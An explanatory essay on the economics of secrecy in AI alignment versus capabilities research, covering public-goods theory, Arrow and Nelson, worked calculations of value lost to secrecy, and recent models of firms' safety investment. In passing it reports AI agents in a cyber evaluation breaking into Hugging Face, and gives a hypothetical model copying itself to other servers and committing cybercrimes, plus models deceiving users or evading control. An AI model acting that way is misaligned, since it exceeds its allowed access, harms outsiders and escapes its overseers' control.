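# Secrecy and the economics of alignment and capabilities research

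## Knowledge as an economic good, and the claim about secrecy

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund two broad kinds of research. Capabilities research makes their systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research makes the systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or shows when they do not. A company can publish a finding of either kind or keep it secret. Economists have studied the same choice in other industries since the late 1950s, and their standard view is that private firms spend too little on knowledge whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves. Secrecy is one way to keep the benefits, but it also stops everyone else from using the finding. Some of the economics suggests that the resulting loss to society is greater for alignment findings than for capabilities findings.

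### The terms

A good is non-rival when one party can use it without leaving less for others. An hour on a computer chip is rival, because while one training run occupies the chip, no other run can use it. A method for training the same model in half the hours is non-rival, because a hundred developers can use it at once.

A good is excludable when its holder can keep others from using it, by secrecy, law or technology. Knowledge is non-rival by nature, but whether it is excludable depends on what its holder does. A training method that only one company's staff know is excludable, but it stops being so soon after the company posts it online. Economists call a good that is both non-rival and non-excludable a public good. One example is a public benchmark, a standard set of problems on which developers compare their models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the supply of hard tests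 for AI models, treats such a benchmark as a public good because one group's use of it does not prevent another's.

Appropriability is the degree to which the producer of knowledge can capture its value as income. It is high for a developer that halves the cost of running its model and keeps the method secret, because the developer can take the savings as profit or undercut its rivals. A group that builds a public benchmark captures much less of the value, because regulators, corporate buyers and the public all learn from the scores but few of them pay the group.

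A spillover is the benefit from one party's research that others receive without paying for it. If a laboratory publishes a way to detect that a model is concealing something, and a rival uses it, the rival's gain is a spillover. The effect of spillovers on incentives depends on the private return, which is what research earns the party that paid for it, and the social return, which is what the research is worth to everyone, including that party. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) argues that free-riding by other firms raises the social return but does not change the private return.

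Suppose the detection method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $50 million to other developers and their customers. If the laboratory itself gains $12 million, it goes ahead. If it gains only $8 million, it drops the project, and society loses $58 million of benefit that would have cost $10 million to produce. The gap between private and social returns can be wide in practice. *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, a University of Hawaii textbook chapter, puts the original inventor's share at a third to a half of the total economic benefit. That range comes from studies of innovations in general, so it indicates the usual size of the gap but does not measure it for AI research.

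### Arrow on why markets underinvest in invention

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a competitive economy puts the right amount of resources into producing knowledge. In the textbook case, competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Arrow named three conditions that can prevent this (uncertainty, indivisibility and inappropriability) and argued that all three apply to invention.

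Nobody can predict a research project's results from the money and talent that go into it. In an ideal economy, a firm could sell contracts that pay out under each possible outcome, to pass the risk to people more willing to bear it. Real economies have only partial substitutes, such as insurance and company shares. Arrow thought these would always fall short for research because a firm with full insurance against failure has less reason to succeed, a problem he called the moral factor and economists now call moral hazard. A laboratory that tries to read a model's intentions from its internal workings therefore cannot insure itself against finding nothing, and must either bear the risk or not do the project. A large company with many small projects acts as its own insurer, though Arrow considered that an imperfect solution.

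Arrow called information indivisible, meaning that it does not come in quantities. A firm needs to learn a production method only once, whether it makes ten units or ten million, and the research costs the same however many firms use the result. Sharing the method with one more user costs very little, so the efficient price is close to zero. At that price the research earns almost nothing, but any higher price turns away users who would have benefited at almost no cost to anyone.

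Inappropriability is the difficulty of charging for information. A buyer can reproduce what he has bought and resell it. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Using information productively also tends to reveal some of it, and Arrow thought legal property rights could only partly prevent these leaks. He gave the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to resist high heat. The users of the metal could perhaps be made to pay for that information. But other inventors who see the result and test chemically related metals also owe something for the first discovery, as does anyone who benefits from what they find. No patent law could identify everyone who owes something.

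Arrow added a difficulty on the buyer's side, which later writers named the disclosure paradox. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he need not pay. If one AI developer offers to sell a rival a training method that, it claims, makes models less likely to deceive their users, the rival will want to see the method before naming a price, but after seeing it can simply use it. If the seller refuses to show it, the rival has to guess, perhaps from the average worth of past methods, and will pay too little for a very good one. A legal right that survives disclosure, or a contract that both sides trust, would solve the seller's problem. Without either, Arrow concluded, the owner's only effective monopoly is its own use of the information. He regarded this as wasteful for society, and he was not sure that it served the owner well either,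 since others might be able to exploit the information better.

An inventor who can charge every user still earns less than the invention could be worth. Arrow showed this for a cost-saving invention, assuming no leaks. As an illustration, suppose buyers want 100 − p units at price p, and competing firms produce at a cost of 60 a unit, so they charge 60 and sell 40 units. An inventor then finds a way to produce at 50. He can charge a royalty of up to 10 a unit, because at anything higher the firms would go back to the old method. With a royalty of 10, the price stays at 60, sales stay at 40, and the inventor earns 400. If the firms had the method for free, the price would fall to 50, sales would rise to 50, and buyers would gain 450. The difference of 50 is what buyers would gain from the ten extra sales, which the royalty prevents.

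A bigger invention leaves a bigger gap. If the new method cuts the cost to 10, the inventor's most profitable royalty is 45, which makes the price 55. He earns 2,025 and buyers gain 212.5 from the slightly lower price. The potential benefit was 3,250, so nearly a third of it reaches nobody. Arrow tentatively interpreted this as a bias against major inventions. He also found that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to invent than an inventor who licenses to competing firms. If costs fall from 60 to 50, a monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 625, so the invention earns it only 225.

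He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to pay for research.

### Nelson on basic research

Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose output is used mainly in other research. Richard Nelson had made that case in 1959 in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". Basic research often proves useful far from where it started. Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weakened strain. They later survived a dose that should have killed them, and he turned his research to finding out why. A firm profits only from uses within its own lines of business, so Nelson thought that a firm with a narrow range of products would find basic research a poor investment, while a firm with a wide range might not. A firm in a competitive market would also have to keep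 an unpatentable finding secret or see its rivals use it.

Nelson used this to argue for public funding of basic research. A private laboratory spends on basic research until the last dollar returns just a dollar to the laboratory. That dollar also benefits others, so its total return is more than a dollar. The fact that private laboratories do some basic research is therefore evidence that society should pay for more of it. The argument assumes that public laboratories cost no more than private ones and produce the same sort of research. Nelson acknowledged that their research differs somewhat and that his proof was therefore not airtight.

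Nelson wanted universities to do much of the basic research because they publish. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, emphasises that open exploratory research also complements and guides companies' own research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his earlier argument but regretted two things. He had explained universities merely as a remedy for market failure, when they have strengths of their own. He had also assumed that basic researchers pay little attention to practical problems. His own study of the transistor persuaded him otherwise, and he listed computer science among the fields where people pursue deep understanding and practical use together. AI research fits that description, which makes it harder to divide into basic research that the public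 should fund and applied research that firms will fund.

### Alignment knowledge and capabilities knowledge

Alignment knowledge consists of findings and methods that make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or that show when they do not. Examples include a training method that makes a model less likely to lie and a test that catches a model behaving differently when it judges that it is unobserved. Capabilities knowledge consists of findings and methods that make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, such as a better network design or a training recipe that needs fewer chips. Safety research is a wider category that includes alignment research, evaluations and defences against misuse. Many sources do not separate these three, in which case "safety research" is the accurate term.

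Alignment and capabilities research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model follow intentions more closely and also makes it a better product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that companies have refined some safety methods extensively and still rely on them in their leading systems. It argues that exploratory safety research is nevertheless probably undersupplied, because it has spillovers and large upfront costs. It leaves open how much of the research that safety will need is exploratory and how much is gradual refinement.

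Alignment research can also do harm. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that brings harm as well as benefits, and notes that supporting alignment research might even increase large-scale risks. Cooperation on safety between geopolitical rivals raises similar worries. Many experts want it, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) acknowledges that some people are suspicious of any cooperation on AI because of the risks it could carry.

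The source of a finding's value matters more to the economics than the researcher's purpose. A finding is capabilities knowledge to the extent that customers pay for what it adds, and alignment knowledge to the extent that it prevents a system from acting against people's intentions. A finding can be both, and an argument about alignment then applies to only part of its value.

### The claim

The claim about secrecy can now be put in steps.

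1. A capabilities finding pays its owner while it stays secret.
2. An alignment finding does much of its good only when rival developers adopt it.
3. One developer's failure can harm everyone, including people who never used its product.
4. So secrecy destroys a larger share of the value of an alignment finding than of a capabilities finding.

It seems plausible that secrecy is profitable in capabilities research, because a developer can sell the use of a model without telling customers how it made the model. The developer earns the most during its lead time, the period before rivals copy or rediscover the method. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of competing laboratories, also assumes that each laboratory keeps its findings private and races the others for a prize. Arrow doubted the value of secrecy because the owner of the knowledge may be badly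 placed to exploit it. That doubt has less force for a large AI developer, which has its own models, computing power and customers, than for a lone inventor.

The premise about adoption depends on whom an alignment method protects. A method that stops models from deceiving people protects only those who deal with models trained with it. The owner cannot protect people who deal with a rival's model unless the rival adopts the method or its customers switch. A cheaper way to run a model is different, because the owner can sell the cheaper service to anyone, so the rival's customers can benefit even if the rival never learns the method.

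A rival's safety failures can harm people who have no dealings with it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives an example from the car industry. In 2018 a brake caliper fault led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles. The fault could lengthen stopping distances, endangering pedestrians and other drivers who never bought a Volkswagen. The paper concludes that companies will invest less in safety than it is worth to society, since they do not bear all the costs of a failure or collect all the benefits of preventing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, adds that the incentive to prevent harms is weaker still when they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

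Other companies can be among the victims. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert capacity from useful production, exposing all the firms to common losses. In a real case from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most widespread harms would affect all of humanity. Scientists who met in Venice warned of catastrophic outcomes from misuse or loss of human control, and therefore called AI safety a global public good, in a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) tests that label against the experience of climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

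Secrecy also does harm in capabilities research. On Arrow's reasoning, a hidden cost saving goes underused, because its owner charges more than the service costs to provide and some buyers go without. The claim is only that the owner of a capabilities finding can deliver a good part of the finding's value through its own sales, while the owner of an alignment finding cannot. The difference between the losses from secrecy in the two cases depends on quantities that the argument leaves open, such as the owner's market share and how much harm one developer's systems do to other people.

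### Two questions

Discussions of secrecy often conflate the amount of research that firms fund with the value society loses when a developer keeps an existing finding secret.

Firms decide how much research to fund based on the private return they expect before the work begins. The other loss arises after the money has been spent, when all that remains to be decided is who gets to use the result. It can be measured by the secrecy loss, the share of a finding's social value that disappears when one developer keeps the finding instead of all adopting it. If a finding would be worth 100 to society with every developer using it and 30 with only its owner using it, the secrecy loss is 70 percent.

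Arrow separated the use of existing information from the incentive to produce more. He argued that once information exists, everyone should have it for no more than the cost of passing it on. This makes the best use of the information but gives no reward for producing it. When a firm profits from an invention, by patenting it or keeping it secret, the information is underused to exactly the extent that the firm succeeds. Leaks discourage the next project, but Arrow considered them an advantage for the use of existing knowledge.

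A policy can therefore increase the sharing of existing findings while discouraging the search for new ones, or do the reverse. A rule that forced developers to publish every alignment finding would eliminate the loss from keeping existing findings secret, but might lead developers to look for fewer new ones. Stronger protection for trade secrets might increase research spending but keep more of the results secret.

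The four-step claim concerns only the use of results. People often infer from it that companies spend too little on alignment research, but this follows only if developers also expect to earn little from alignment compared with what it is worth to everyone. That further premise can be false even when the claim is true. A developer might spend heavily on alignment because customers will not buy a model that ignores their instructions, then keep every result secret. Its spending would be ample, but the secrecy loss would be large. Conversely, a university group that publishes all its tests for deceptive models causes no secrecy loss, but may have waited years for funding.

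## How much value secrecy destroys: a worked calculation

A simple formula gives the secrecy loss. Let V(owner) be the finding's value to society when only the owner uses it, and V(all) its value when every developer does. Then

secrecy loss = 1 − V(owner) ÷ V(all)

Both values include the owner's profit, the customers' savings and any harm that people avoid. The examples use invented figures that a reader can check by hand. They show what the loss depends on, but not how large it is in reality.

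### An alignment method in three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories are developing powerful AI systems, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. One laboratory then discovers an alignment method that cuts the risk to 5 percent at any laboratory that uses it. The world avoids catastrophe only if all three laboratories do, so the chance of avoiding it is the product of each laboratory's chance.

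| Laboratories using the method | Chance of no catastrophe | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 72.90% | |
| One | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95% | 4.05 |
| Two | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 81.23% | 8.33 |
| Three | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.74% | 12.84 |

If society values every percentage point equally, the secrecy loss is 1 − 4.05 ÷ 12.84, or about 68 percent. The strength of the method hardly affects the loss, which would be 70 percent even if the method removed a laboratory's risk altogether. The number of laboratories matters more. With five equal laboratories, the loss would be 82 percent.

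Secrecy destroys much less value if the laboratory that poses most of the danger holds the method. Suppose one laboratory has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other two have 2 percent each. Without the method, the chance of no catastrophe is 76.8 percent. If the dangerous laboratory has the method and keeps it secret, the chance rises to 86.4 percent. Sharing it with the other two would raise the chance only to 88.2 percent. Secrecy therefore loses 1.8 of the 11.4 percentage points available, or about 16 percent of the value.

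If one of the careful laboratories holds the method instead, the chance rises only to 77.6 percent and the secrecy loss is 93 percent. When the risks are small, the loss is roughly the share of the total danger that lies outside the owner's laboratory. Laboratories that find many alignment methods may also take more care with their own systems, in which case the larger loss would be more typical.

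The secrecy loss also depends on whether the laboratories' systems fail independently. Laboratories that build similar systems in similar ways may share a flaw. In the extreme case, all unprotected systems fail in the same rare circumstances, which arise with a probability of 10 percent, and the method protects a system in half of those cases. One unprotected laboratory then keeps the world's risk at 10 percent, so adoption by the owner alone does not reduce the risk and the secrecy loss is 100 percent.

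The calculation also assumes that laboratories do not change their behaviour when they become safer. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The same model shows how much one laboratory can achieve alone, although by slowing down rather than by adopting a method. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. If a rule makes all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6 percent. One laboratory acting alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the full reduction, close to the 32 percent in the example above. These probabilities describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

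### A cost-saving method

Now suppose the three laboratories each sell 100 units of an AI service at a price of 12, and each unit costs 10 to provide. One laboratory discovers a way to cut the cost to 8. If all three used it, they would save 2 on each of 300 units, or 600 in total. The social value is the same whether the laboratories keep the saving as profit or pass it on to customers. If the laboratory that discovered the method keeps it secret and its sales stay the same, the total saving is 200. The secrecy loss is two thirds, almost exactly what it was for the alignment method.

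The owner will probably not stay at 100 units, though. It can set its price just under 12 and take customers from its rivals. Suppose that its market share grows from a third to 60 percent, or 180 units. The saving is now 360 and the secrecy loss falls to 40 percent. (The calculation leaves out the extra sales that a much lower price would bring, which Arrow's royalty example covers.)

The owner's profit gives a misleading idea of this loss. Before the discovery, the owner earned 2 on each of 100 units, or 200. Afterwards it earns almost 4 on each of 180 units, or about 720. Its profit rises by about 520, close to the 600 that the method would be worth if everyone used it. But only 360 of that increase comes from cheaper production. The other 160 is business stealing, since rivals used to earn 2 on each of the 80 units that the owner took from them. So a secret can be very profitable for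 its owner while society loses 40 percent of the finding's potential value.

With three equal laboratories, secrecy destroys about two thirds of the value of an alignment or a capabilities finding. Both kinds of finding are non-rival, so non-rivalry alone cannot make the loss larger for one than for the other. A capabilities finding earns its owner money while it stays secret, but that money may come largely from rivals, so it doesn't show that secrecy destroys less value. If secrecy is worse for alignment, the reason could be what customers can buy, how soon rivals rediscover a finding, or the danger that capabilities bring when they spread.

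### What customers can buy

The fall from two thirds to 40 percent came entirely from customers switching to the owner. If every customer switched and the owner could serve them all, no value would be lost.

Switching to the owner does not protect a customer from a catastrophe at a rival laboratory. In the alignment example, the customer still faces a 10 percent risk from each of the other two laboratories. The alignment loss therefore stays near 68 percent while the capabilities loss falls, and the gap between them widens as the owner's market share grows.

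This holds only for danger that remains when a laboratory loses customers. Some harm comes from use, as when a model misleads someone who asks it for advice. If all the danger were of that kind, and a laboratory's risk grew in proportion to its sales, an owner with 60 percent of the market would bring the alignment loss down to about 40 percent as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the hazard of having a model in use from the hazard of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Losing customers does not directly reduce the training hazard, and it might even free some chips for more training if the laboratory can still pay for them.

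Other AI companies cannot pay a rival to be safer either, even though one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues.

That exposure gives the owner of an alignment method a reason to share it. In the example with equal risks, giving the method to both rivals raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by almost 9 percentage points, which benefits the owner as well as everyone else. The owner has to weigh this against whatever market advantage it loses, which may be small for some methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference of AI scientists, notes that certain safety advances give little competitive edge while serving a common interest. It compares them to the safety information and standards on which the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus collaborate. Where that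 is true, secrecy harms the public a great deal and benefits the owner very little, so the owner might be easy to persuade to share.

### How soon rivals rediscover a finding

Secrecy does no further harm once rivals rediscover the finding. Suppose a finding stays useful for 36 months and secrecy wastes two thirds of its value each month until then. The finding loses 11 percent of its lifetime value if rediscovery takes 6 months, and 44 percent if it takes 24. The same calculation applies to both kinds of finding, so it produces an asymmetry only if rivals are slower to rediscover one kind than the other.

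Alignment findings may plausibly take longer than capabilities findings to reach rival laboratories. Rivals search hardest for findings that make money. When one laboratory suddenly cuts its prices, the others also learn that there is something to look for, whereas a model that has become less inclined to deceive may look the same from outside. Yet alignment researchers have tended to share their work openly. Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability (methods for reading a model's internal workings) to influence practice across the field eventually, even if legal protection delays them, and point to the field's tradition of open papers and open-source code. Measurements would be needed to tell which effect is stronger.

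The timing of secrecy also matters more for an alignment method than for a cost saving. A cost saving is worth about the same each month if sales are steady, but danger may be concentrated in a short period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which AI systems take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain, with three quarters of the danger in the last 3 months. If the three laboratories' risks followed that pattern, keeping an alignment method secret for the first 15 months and then sharing it would lose about a sixth of its value, while keeping it secret for just the last 3 months would lose about half.

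### Whether spreading capabilities adds danger

The calculation so far includes only the money the cost-saving method saves. If cheaper or stronger AI also makes a catastrophe more likely, sharing the method is worth less, and the loss from secrecy may be smaller too.

In the earlier case, each laboratory saves 200. Suppose that each rival that adopts the method also causes expected harm worth 100, perhaps because it is careless, while the more careful owner causes none. Adoption by everyone is then worth 600 minus 200, or 400. Adoption by the owner alone is worth 200, so the secrecy loss is 50 percent. If each rival caused harm worth 200, sharing would add nothing, and if the harm were greater, secrecy would be better for society.

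This works only if the rivals' use is more dangerous than the owner's. If the owner's use also caused harm worth 100, its net value would be 100, against 300 for use by all three laboratories, and the secrecy loss would again be two thirds. The argument therefore needs a reason why the danger grows faster than the number of users, such as a closer race between developers or access for people who intend harm, and not just the claim that capabilities are dangerous.

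Spreading capabilities may not even intensify racing. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories slow down when they all publish every capabilities finding immediately, because none can get ahead. The paper adds that real releases are delayed, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

### Best shots, total effort and weakest links

The alignment examples gave losses of 16, 68 and 100 percent partly because they made different assumptions about how the laboratories' safety efforts combine. In economics, a lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, and most early theory assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount everyone gets equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot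 rule it equals the largest.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work, total effort counts. If attackers will come over the lowest point, the weakest link counts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best shot counts.

The rules produce very different incentives. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs a laboratory 1. Each of three laboratories gains 10 if no catastrophe happens. A laboratory working alone adds effort until the marginal benefit, 10e^(−x), equals the marginal cost, 1. That gives x ≈ 2.3 and a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

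Under total effort, the three laboratories together also stop at 2.3. Once one has supplied that much, the others gain nothing by adding more, so they free-ride. But the three together gain 30 from safety, which would justify raising x to 3.4, for about a 97 percent chance of safety. More laboratories would raise the ideal amount further without raising the amount they supply.

Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the minimum is wasted, so each laboratory does best to match the others up to its own limit of 2.3. If all three reach 2.3, that is also the best outcome for the group, because raising the minimum takes extra effort from every laboratory. Hirshleifer likewise found that the shortfall is much smaller under this rule. Matching can still fail in two ways. If each laboratory expects the others to stop at 1, it will stop at 1 too. And if one laboratory gains only 2 from safety,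 it will stop at 0.7, and the world's chance of safety falls to 50 percent whatever the others do. Under the total-effort rule, that laboratory's low effort would not have mattered, because one that gained more from safety would have done the work.

Varian concludes from this that when members' costs differ, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of effort. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost.

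Under the best-shot rule, only one laboratory has a reason to make any effort. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is worst here, although in Varian's model, where each party's cost per unit of effort is constant, it is no worse than under total effort. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported Hirshleifer's view of free-riding. In games where players moved in turn, subjects free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as the paper predicted.

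Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied the distinction to goods that states supply to the whole world. He calls best shots single best efforts, and he adds goods that depend on mutual restraint, where states must agree not to do something. He classes asteroid defence and knowledge as single best efforts, and disease eradication as a weakest link. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* explains that nobody can eradicate a disease if a single country fails to eliminate it. Each country's decision therefore tends to depend on what the others do.

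Discovering an alignment method is a best-shot problem, because only one laboratory has to succeed if it shares the result. Adoption is different, because every laboratory that doesn't use the method remains as dangerous as before. When the laboratories' risks are independent, adoption follows the total-effort rule fairly closely, since each laboratory contributes its own reduction in risk whatever the others do. When the laboratories share a flaw, adoption follows the weakest-link rule. If the discoverer keeps the method secret, the other laboratories have to rediscover it before they can adopt it, or do without it.

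The two stages may also need different remedies. Hirshleifer's result predicts the most free-riding in discovery, so the main difficulty there is getting someone to pay for it. In adoption, a laboratory may be willing to use a method if it knows the others are using it, but the least concerned laboratory can spoil the result for all of them.

### Two attempts to apply the scheme to AI

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), published by the research group AI Impacts, is an early application of Barrett's categories to the development of AI far beyond human abilities. Wulfsohn treats the technical problem of keeping such a system under control and giving it the right values as a single best effort, comparable to asteroid defence. Solving it would often be in some country's own interest, so he expects that governments would make a substantial attempt.

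That view of best shots is more optimistic than Hirshleifer's, but the two can be reconciled. A country that gains more from a solution than the solution costs will pay for it alone, though perhaps not as much as the rest of the world would like. If no single country gains enough, each may wait for another to pay. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with the means and motive to supply a public good whatever others do. They note that great powers might supply AI safety this way, through standards that mainly serve themselves, though uncoordinated action could also intensify a race.

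Wulfsohn is more worried about who would get the benefits. Leaders who controlled such a system might use it for their own country or their political allies. Preventing that requires mutual restraint, which is hard to enforce in Barrett's scheme. Fear of being on the losing side could also start a race in which countries neglect safety. Wulfsohn's model is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, perhaps supported by a treaty among the countries able to build such systems.

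He acknowledges that the analysis covers only a world in which governments lead AI development, because Barrett's framework deals with government incentives. This was not the case in 2016 and is not now. He also notes that his expectation that someone would try to solve the technical problem assumes there is no race.

Wulfsohn also supposes that the first system of this kind might be able to shape the world according to its controllers' preferences. If so, an alignment method matters only if the first developer uses it. Secrecy therefore does no harm if the method's owner is first, but otherwise destroys all the method's value. With three equally placed laboratories, the expected loss is again two thirds, and it shrinks as the owner's lead grows.

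Blomquist and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, consider companies as well as states and apply each of Hirshleifer's rules to AI safety. Common standards for safety assessment depend on total effort, with enough participation to stop developers from moving to places with lighter rules. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Fundamental advances, such as better methods of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system will behave as specified), follow the best-shot rule. For these, Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on the key technical problems while making sure that the solutions can spread.

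It also distinguishes safety from the tools that produce it. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefit of a lower risk of global catastrophe, but some of the tools can be withheld. Alignment methods can therefore be club goods (non-rival but excludable), even though the safety they produce is a public good.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with calling AI safety a global public good. Making everyone responsible can dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. Poorer countries have little say in setting safety requirements and may suspect that the requirements will slow their development. The overlap between safety and capabilities research also complicates sharing. Incident-response procedures, tools for detecting harmful content and shutdown mechanisms can be shared with little risk, but much technical alignment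 research may also make systems more capable. Sharing such research carries some danger of spreading capabilities, which the calculation should subtract from the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure might spread the useful principles while protecting sensitive details.

The paper also acknowledges that the label might discourage private investment in safety research, because companies would expect to share their advances while paying for them alone. Arrow described this conflict between using knowledge and producing it.

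## Models of how much safety research competing firms pay for

A company that has to share its safety findings may spend less on safety research, but it may still spend a good deal if safer systems bring in money. Several recent papers work out when that happens, and the answer depends on what kind of accident the research prevents.

### One provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The model provider and the agencies can all reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training.

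The players move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each firm over a fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step, because each player chooses with the later steps in mind.

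A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data that the provider trains on and k is the amount that the firm adds. The cost a would remain even after perfect training, b sets how much accidents cost a firm with little data, and β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulate. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fit any one firm's task less well than the firm's own. If ρ is one half, 100 examples from the provider help a firm as much as 10 of its own, but the provider's examples, unlike its own, also help every other firm.

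The fee depends on how much a firm would lose by going without the model while its rivals kept it. Tsoy uses Nash bargaining, a standard model in which two parties divide the gain from a deal according to their bargaining power, and assumes that the provider and each firm take the other firms' deals as given. If an agency gains 10 from the chatbot and the provider has 40 percent of the bargaining power, a subscription costs the agency 4 plus the cost of running the model. A charge per unit of text earns the provider less, because it raises the agency's cost on every sale. Under either pricing scheme, the provider profits from safety even though it never pays for an accident, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

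The firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. This is business stealing again, but here it increases safety. For five firms whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a small cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the whole industry. If β is 1 and the provider does little, each firm ends up with about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

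That isn't necessarily too much for society, because customers also gain when lower costs bring lower prices. In the five-firm example, the ideal amount is slightly more than the firms choose once customers' gain is counted. If the services are more alike (0.8 on the same scale), the firms choose more than the ideal even with that gain counted. Neither comparison counts injuries to customers. Tsoy considers those in an appendix and finds that they can lower the ideal amount of safety training. Safer firms have lower costs and sell more, and if training cannot prevent most of the harm, more sales can mean more injuries.

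The provider has the opposite problem and does too little training. Suppose it could spend 12 on training that would save each of the five firms 4 on its own training, or 20 altogether. With half the bargaining power, it collects 2 from each firm, or 10 in total, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would be willing to pay 12 between them, but each bargains separately, after the provider has decided how much training to do. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

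In that example the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without making the chatbots any less safe. Each firm tops up the provider's training to the same total, so when the provider does less, five firms separately pay to fill the same gap. The provider's choice sets the level of safety only if it does so much that the firms add nothing. It may then spend too little for the industry, because it collects only part of the gain, or too much, because competition raises what each firm will pay for a safer model. In the five-firm example with subscriptions, it spends too little if it has less than about 43 percent of the bargaining power.

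As more firms enter the market, each sells less and so spends less on its own training, but the provider has more customers for its training. Total safety falls as firms join a small market and rises as they join a large one. Shifting part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

All of this concerns frequent, lower-impact errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents decline smoothly as training data grow. The exclusion matters a great deal because the incentive depends on how accidents affect a firm's costs. Frequent accidents change those costs, and therefore the price the firm will pay for a safer model, but a disaster that has never happened affects neither.

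### Everyday failures and rare disasters

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that firms underinvest in preventing disasters. He separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders, and frequent small accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. A chatbot giving a customer bad advice is a frequent accident that hurts a customer. Trout's example of a rare accident that hurts outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

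Competition gives companies a strong reason to prevent everyday accidents. Trout's example is hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as facts. Customers avoid using unreliable models for high-stakes work, such as the core activities of banks, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward, because nobody can see that a company has prevented something that probably would not have happened that year anyway.

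A hypothetical company worth $100 billion is considering two research projects that cost $50 million each. The first fixes a fault that would drive away customers worth $100 million to the company, so the company pays for it. The second removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion, so its expected benefit to the world is also $100 million. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so the second project is worth at most $10 million to its owners, and they turn it down.

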